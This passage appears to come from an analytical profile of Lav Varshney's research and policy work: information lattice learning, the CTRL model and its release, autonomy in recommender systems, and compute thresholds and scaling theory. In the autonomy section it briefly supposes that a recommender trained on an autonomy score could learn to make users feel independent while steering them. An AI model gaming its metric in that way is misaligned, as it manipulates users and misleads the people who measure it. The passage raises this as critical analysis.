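In the interview, Varshney cited two start-ups as examples of a different approach to AI. Kocree uses information lattice learning to let people take songs apart and recombine the pieces into new ones. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, in *Lav Varshney*, describes it as a social platform for making music together. Varshney said that this also "seems to improve people's wellbeing". In *AI-Aided Co-Creation for Wellbeing* (2021), Yu, Evans and colleagues, including Varshney, had argued that creative work in groups satisfies psychological needs for mastery, connection with others and autonomy. Their argument is a reason to expect a benefit, but it doesn't measure the effect on Kocree's users.

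According to the University of Illinois, Ensaras helps companies that discharge wastewater choose a treatment, reduces energy use at treatment plants and develops sensors that analyse data on the device. Varshney worries that a system that misclassifies wastewater could cause a cholera epidemic, so Ensaras is a more important example for his safety claim than Kocree, but its technology is less well documented. He said Kocree uses lattice learning but did not say what Ensaras uses, and the university mentions only "advanced analytics".

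There appears to be no independent evaluation of either company's results. Varshney also has a commercial interest in the argument as Kocree's co-founder and chief executive. In *The Information Lattice Transform*, his slides for a talk at Brookhaven, Varshney (2025) described the method as "directly human-controllable" and "IP-liability free", and as a path to artificial general intelligence that doesn't depend on ever-larger models. The claim about liability is too strong. Bach's chorales are out of copyright, but a program that recombines recent songs could infringe someone's rights, however few songs it learned from.

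### CTRL

Five years before the interview, while on leave at Salesforce, Varshney had helped build the opposite kind of system, a language model that users could steer but whose rules nobody could read. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) presented it in *CTRL*. The model had 1.63 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and was trained on 140 GB of text.

They steered it with control codes. During training, every stretch of text began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model learned the probability of each word $x_i$ given the words before it and the code $c$:

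$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

A user could then pick the code. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening story under the code for horror and a satisfied customer's comments under the code for reviews. Web addresses also worked as codes. When the team changed the year in an invented CNN address about a US president, the model wrote about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018.

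The codes also allowed a limited kind of inspection. The team could use Bayes' rule, $p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$, to rank the most likely sources of a given sentence. The results were fragile. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top source from a forum for unpopular opinions to a forum for simple explanations. Keskar and colleagues warn that the ranking does not indicate whether a sentence is true.

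Users could only ask for what the codes covered. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared its own method with CTRL and found matching codes for five of its seven topics, but none for space or the military. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) makes a similar criticism and adds that building a dataset with new codes and training a model on it takes a lot of work. Today's chatbots take instructions in ordinary language, which removes most of this limit.

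### Releasing a model and losing control of it

Salesforce published the full model. OpenAI had made the opposite choice in February 2019, when it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Before releasing CTRL, the team asked experts at the non-profit Partnership on AI to review the plan, and worked through scenarios of malicious use. The download came with a code of conduct that was not legally binding, and Salesforce asked users to report by email how they were using the model.

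Varshney, Keskar and Socher explained the reasoning behind this in *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), a paper from the same month. They thought developers' self-restraint would fail because public rankings keep whole research communities chasing the same scores, and people absorbed in a race judge its risks badly. Withholding a model also achieves little once others know it can be built. A student using computing power from Google had reportedly already reproduced GPT-2.

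Their second argument is that users freely adapt released AI models, much as American farmers once ran washing machines and butter churns off the engine of Ford's Model T. Adapting a model is easy because retraining its last few layers takes little computing power. Some of the results are useful, such as versions of Google's language model BERT for medicine and patent law, but DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude images of women, was also an adaptation of an existing image model.

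Bias can also reinforce itself. If a model rarely recommends people from some group for promotion, those people have less reason to acquire new skills and their employer has less reason to train them. The next model then learns from data in which the first model's prediction has come true. Varshney and colleagues conclude that developers and users should share responsibility, and that someone should monitor models after release, as regulators do with drugs.

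The comparison with drugs shows a weakness in CTRL's own release, because regulators can't recall a model as they can a drug once people have downloaded it. People with harmful plans were also unlikely to report them by email. The paper argues convincingly that publishing a model puts it beyond its developer's control. This counts against the idea that safety comes from openness, at least when openness means publishing the model.

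### When the system steers the user

Machines can also control people. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) takes autonomy to require freedom from controlling influences and the capacity to act intentionally. Systems that choose posts, products or videos threaten that freedom by design, because their owners want to change what people do. They often also threaten the capacity to act intentionally, because users must accept the terms or go without the service. He cites an experiment in which predictive text made people's writing shorter, more predictable and less colourful.

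Kush's 2016 papers had left media recommendation out of safety because its errors do little harm. Lav is instead concerned that a recommender can weaken autonomy by being accurate.

Researchers have mathematical measures for fairness and privacy but not for autonomy, so Varshney proposes borrowing one from psychology, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. This questionnaire measures whether people act in line with their own values, whether they take an interest in their own experience, and how easily others control them. Averaging the scores over many users would give a measure of the system rather than of any one person. Developers could then train the system on human feedback to respect autonomy.

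This is a position paper with no experiment. The index measures a lasting trait, so researchers can learn little about a recommender from an average score unless they compare similar people who do and don't use the recommender. Training a system on the score would be riskier than measuring it, because the system might learn to make people feel independent while steering them. Varshney leaves open whether a purely mathematical measure could replace the questionnaire.

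### How far the white-box claim holds

The claim about "nearly all applications" is too broad. Information lattice learning explains data and isn't designed to write an essay or a computer program. In music, it did worst on long-range structure, which any long text also has. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some signals are irreducibly complex and have no simple rules to find. Varshney's own 2025 slides cite a report that GPT-5 Pro had improved a mathematical bound in a published paper. Language models have since solved much harder problems, and no readable system does anything comparable.

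The claim is much more plausible for narrow tasks with a few meaningful measurements. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on data of that kind, and readings from a treatment plant may well qualify. Someone would have to test both kinds of model on data from real plants to find out.

Even there, readability doesn't prevent harm by itself. Like inherently safe design in the 2016 papers, it depends on a competent reader. The music students lost many of their marks by reversing a conditional probability, reading the chance of the present chord given the past one as the chance of the past chord given the present one. A plant operator who made the same mistake about contamination and a sensor reading could release unsafe water. People can also understand a rule without knowing why it holds, a distinction Varshney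 draws in his slides. And some readable rules are bad. "Show each user whatever keeps them watching longest" is clear, but it is what his autonomy paper objects to.

The alternative is to inspect black boxes, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found millions of patterns of activity inside one of its language models that matched recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the bridge pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge, which showed that the pattern affected what it wrote. But they found only a small share of the model's concepts and said that finding all of them with the same method would cost too much.

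This supports Varshney where a mistake could poison a town's water and a readable model can do the job, because an inspector who can see only some of a black box's concepts may miss the one that causes the mistake. But it is a poor reason to give up language models for work that no readable model can do, since partial inspection is better than none. Yu and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using lattice learning to find readable patterns inside neural networks, though they haven't shown that this works on a large one.

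Varshney doesn't ask anyone to abandon large models. In the same interview he said he could "definitely see their place in a variety of applications" and pointed to his own work on them at Salesforce. He still works on them, and his University of Illinois publication list includes recent papers on watermarking language model output and on large neural networks for chemistry, one of the two fields where he and his colleagues first demonstrated the lattice method.

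## AI policy: the White House year and the case against regulating by compute alone

In some of his recent work on large models, Varshney studies whether anyone can use the computation and data that go into an AI system to predict what it will be able to do. Policymakers face the same question, and he spent a year among them on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president.

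### The year at the White House

Varshney started as a White House Fellow in September 2022. The fellowship places 11 to 19 people a year, most of them not scientists, with senior officials. He worked on AI and wireless communication with Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology. The AI work picked up after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In his 2024 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, he said "the White House itself can't actually do anything". Departments and agencies carry out policy, so much of his job was collecting their ideas and coordinating what they did next.

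Some of his work was diplomatic. The United States and the European Union signed an arrangement on AI collaboration during his year, and he helped put it into practice. The two sides have different rules, so officials had to work out how governments, and eventually companies, could share data and do joint research. He also worked with India on two task forces, one for research and one for industry, covering 5G and 6G, the current and next generations of mobile networks. He helped organize a Washington meeting on 6G that led about ten countries to agree on a joint statement of principles.

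The best-known result was President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023. Varshney says he contributed "quite significantly" to certain sections, which he didn't name, but was "only one small piece" of the whole effort. The order ran to 111 pages in the White House's format and covered subjects including national security, immigration, fairness and deepfakes.

Its most debated rule set a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which legal requirements applied. Any company training a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations had to tell the federal government about its plans, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$. The order didn't ban such models or require a licence for them. President Trump revoked it on January 20,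 2025, the day he took office.

### Resources and capabilities

A government can "regulate resources like compute and data, but not capabilities", Varshney said in the interview. But officials care about capabilities, such as whether a model might help someone build a weapon. A rule about compute therefore depends on a belief about how compute affects capabilities. Without a theory of that relationship, policymakers are working "a little bit blindly". Varshney wants information theory to supply one, a natural hope because the field can already calculate how many bits a given channel will carry.

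He overstates the point about capabilities. A government can test a finished model and delay its release if the tests show it does something dangerous. But a thief may have copied the model by then, and testers can miss an ability that a more skilful user later draws out. The argument is strongest before training starts, when there is no model to test and resources are all anyone can measure.

It also isn't an argument for abolishing thresholds. Varshney's complaint is that nobody knows where to put them.

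### Learning as decoding

Nayak and Varshney (2024) tried to build such a theory in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*. They represent training as a network that links each text to the concepts it could teach. The model learns a concept from a text only if it already knows every other concept in that text.

Suppose one text involves only fractions, a second fractions and percentages, and a third percentages and compound interest. The model learns fractions from the first text. Percentages are then the only unknown in the second, and once it learns those, compound interest is the only unknown in the third. Without the first text, it would learn nothing from the other two.

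Wi-Fi and 5G equipment repairs damaged messages in a similar way, using low-density parity-check codes. The sender adds equations that link several symbols of the message. When an equation has only one missing symbol, the receiver can work it out, which may leave another equation with only one missing symbol. Engineers have good formulas for how many missing symbols such a code can recover. Nayak and Varshney use those formulas to estimate how many concepts a model will learn.

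They assume that the number of concepts a model has room for, $R$, is proportional to its number of parameters, $N$. The number of texts, $T$, is proportional to the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, $D$. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a fixed compute budget $C$ forces a choice between a bigger model and more text:

$$\max_{R,T}\;R\,\big(1-\Pr\{\text{a concept stays unlearned}\}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 6ND\le C$$

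A model that is too big for its data stops learning early, when most texts still contain two or more unknown concepts, while one that is too small learns all it has room for and gains nothing from the remaining text. Nayak and Varshney prove that as the compute budget rises, the best model size $N$ and amount of data $D$ grow by the same factor. With 100 times the compute, a developer should make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text.

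The proof rules out the alternatives. If texts became ever scarcer relative to concepts, the share of concepts learned would fall to zero. If texts became ever more plentiful, the model would already have learned nearly everything it could hold, so a slightly larger model trained on slightly less text would learn more.

Researchers at DeepMind had found this rule by experiment in 2022, and it is known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained. Earlier theories of this kind had assumed the rule, so deriving it is an advance. But Nayak and Varshney compared their predicted sizes with DeepMind's at only one budget, $5.76\times10^{23}$ operations, which is not enough to test a growth rate. The predicted sizes also depend on constants they chose, including 200,000 parameters per concept and 800,000 tokens per text. That is about the length of *War and Peace*, yet in their example a text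 involves only six concepts on average.

They also derived a minimum for a model's prediction error and compared it with DeepMind's fitted curve. Real models had errors above the minimum, which is consistent with the theory, but Nayak and Varshney acknowledge that the gap could mean either that better designs are possible or that their minimum is too low.

### Sudden abilities and plateaus

Emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as a model grows, is the part of the theory that matters most to a regulator. Nayak and Varshney add a second network, in which concepts support skills and basic skills support advanced ones. Two skills become linked when they appear together often enough in the training texts. Nayak and Varshney then assume that these links can be chained, so a model that can combine chemistry with cooking, and cooking with poetry, can also combine chemistry with poetry.

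In a random network, chaining has an abrupt effect. Let $c$ be the average number of links per skill. The share of skills that belong to one giant connected group, $\gamma$, satisfies

$$\gamma=1-e^{-c\gamma}$$

With one link per skill or fewer, the only solution is zero, because the network consists of small fragments. At 1.5 links the giant group contains 58% of skills, and at 3 links it contains 94%. A task that needs $m$ skills succeeds with probability at least $\gamma^m$, the chance that all of them are in the group. For a five-skill task, this chance is 7% at 1.5 links and 74% at 3. More compute means more text and more links, so a modest increase in the compute budget can take a model from almost always failing a task to often succeeding at it.

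Accuracy plateaus when a task draws on skills at very different levels. In one of their illustrations, 40% of the subtasks need skills around level 20 out of 100, 40% around level 60, and the rest around level 95. If the model masters each group before it starts on the next, its accuracy will stall near 40% and again near 80%. Flat test scores may therefore precede another jump, so an official who sees them could be wrong to conclude that the model has reached its limit.

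But that official can't use the theory to predict whether another jump is coming. The curves for emergence and plateaus are numerical illustrations with invented values, such as 1,000 skills at each level, and Nayak and Varshney didn't fit them to any real model's results. They don't predict any specific capability. To forecast when a model could design a dangerous virus, someone would need to know which skills the task requires, how advanced they are and how often training texts combine them, and nobody has that information.

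Researchers also disagree about whether emergence is real. Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues argued in 2023 that it often comes from how researchers mark answers. If a problem has five steps and a model's accuracy on each rises steadily from 60% to 90%, its chance of getting all five right jumps from 8% to 59%. Nayak and Varshney accept this but maintain that an underlying ability to combine skills still appears abruptly. Their own formula makes the two explanations hard to separate, because raising $\gamma$ to the power $m$ would produce a steep curve even if $\gamma$ rose smoothly. The difference matters for policy because, if the steps improve gradually, a regulator can track them and anticipate the jump.

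### Computation spent on answering

A threshold on training compute doesn't count the computation a model uses after training. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and the same model may do much better when it has more time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) extended the framework to cover this later computation. The paper appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in February 2026, according to the State University of New York.

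Ellis-Mohr and colleagues first had to repair the 2024 model, which sometimes predicted that accuracy would improve as developers moved away from the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters. That contradicts what researchers have observed. In the new version, texts no longer have to bring skills together, and a language model acquires a skill once it has learned enough of the concepts behind it. They say this version still produces the Chinchilla rule, emergence and plateaus. That is reassuring about the conclusions, but it also means that quite different mechanisms can produce the same curves, so a matching curve is poor evidence for any one of them.

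In the extended theory, answering is a walk through the network of skills. A task requires $m$ skills in order. At each step the model has some chance of choosing the right next skill and some chance of applying it correctly, and $r$ is the product of the two. The probability of finishing within $n$ steps is the probability of at least $m$ successes in $n$ tries:

$$P(\text{success})=\sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}r^{j}(1-r)^{n-j}$$

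If a task requires three skills and each step has a 50% chance of success, a model allowed three steps finishes it 12.5% of the time. With the same training compute, it finishes 66% of the time when allowed six steps and 98% when allowed twelve.

A model can also try several branches at each step and keep the best one. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show that branching works better than a single chain of reasoning when steps usually fail, and worse when each step is likely to succeed. For very small $r$ and a large enough budget, $b$ branches multiply the chance of success by about $b^{m/2}$, or about 64 with four branches and six skills.

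These results overstate the model's performance because they assume that it never loses its progress and that a perfect checker always picks the best branch. A proof assistant comes close to such a checker for formal mathematics, but nothing does for a business plan. The gains from extra thinking should therefore be largest where answers are easy to check, so a regulator can't apply one conversion rate to every task.

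Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compared the framework's curves with published results on individual tasks, on MMLU (a broad knowledge test), and on the Chinchilla rule. The theory also reproduces a pattern seen in reasoning models, where accuracy rises by roughly equal amounts each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Researchers already knew of these patterns, so reproducing them is an easier test than predicting a new one.

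### Thresholds as a first filter

The 2025 paper contains some of the best evidence against relying on a fixed threshold. It cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six every year. At a factor of three, a capability that took $10^{26}$ operations in 2023 would take less than $4\times10^{24}$ three years later, well below the order's threshold. Meanwhile, the computation used for leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models while missing smaller ones that have the capabilities it was meant to catch.

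Developers also have a financial reason to train smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, running it has used as much compute as training it. Popular models easily pass that point, so the savings from running a smaller model may outweigh the cost of training it for longer.

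Defenders of thresholds reply that compute was only meant to be a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that developers can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders can check it fairly easily, and a high threshold spares almost every company and university from any paperwork. On this view, the threshold doesn't need to measure danger accurately, because the models that exceed it are then tested more closely for danger.

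The 2023 order fits this description quite well. It defined the models it covered partly by how well they performed at tasks that pose serious security risks, and used $10^{26}$ operations as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write a better criterion.

The reply is convincing for models above the compute threshold but weaker for those below it, since a model that the filter misses never reaches the tests. Someone also still has to choose the threshold and decide when to change it, which requires the kind of theory Varshney is looking for.

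State laws now combine several tests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to define a frontier model, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also singles out companies above $500 million in revenue. Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it sells anything.

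The federal government has moved towards examining the models themselves. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Early access lets officials directly test capabilities, which Varshney thought they lacked the means to regulate. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how the administration weighs compute against test results under the framework.

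### Spreading AI and choosing what to study

Varshney also thinks national competitiveness depends on spreading AI through every industry and part of society, as well as on inventing better systems. He wants more scientists and engineers to serve in government because their training gives them a different perspective.

His main proposal for research policy is more "Jeffersonian" science. American agencies such as the Department of Defense pay for research that serves their missions, while the National Science Foundation supports work driven by curiosity. Jeffersonian science combines the two, with researchers following their curiosity on questions whose answers would directly help a mission. Varshney thinks such work is often overlooked, and that government needs more analysts to find it. Academics also miss some problems because nobody has told them the problems exist. His scaling theory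 is a fair example of Jeffersonian science, since it is abstract mathematics that a regulator could use if it worked. The proposal is vague about which agency would pay.

He has brought the idea to Stony Brook. In *Director Lav Varshney shares his vision for Stony Brook's AI Innovation Institute* (Stony Brook AI Innovation Institute, 2025), he describes a "T-shaped" research mission that combines deep work on the foundations of AI with spreading AI across other fields. He wants departments to teach AI within their own subjects, as many already teach writing. Stony Brook researchers can use Empire AI, New York State's $400 million computing project. SUNY lists him as the lead on a project that funds ten seed grants for AI research and diffusion, which began in August 2026.

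Some of his other technical work also touches on policy. The University of Illinois lists *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, a 2025 preprint he wrote with four co-authors. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that lets software recognise machine-made text. Diffusion language models are harder to watermark by the usual methods because they don't have to generate text from left to right. He also co-wrote *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a paper on the moral judgments of groups of language models. The team presented it at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris in February 2026.

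Varshney's example of danger in the interview is misclassified wastewater, which worries him at Ensaras. He calls this "not a long-term threat" but something to worry about now. He was explaining why he works on water treatment, so the remark is not a verdict on extinction risk. No compute threshold would catch this hazard, because the model at a treatment plant could be tiny. Preventing that kind of accident is a job for whoever regulates the plant.
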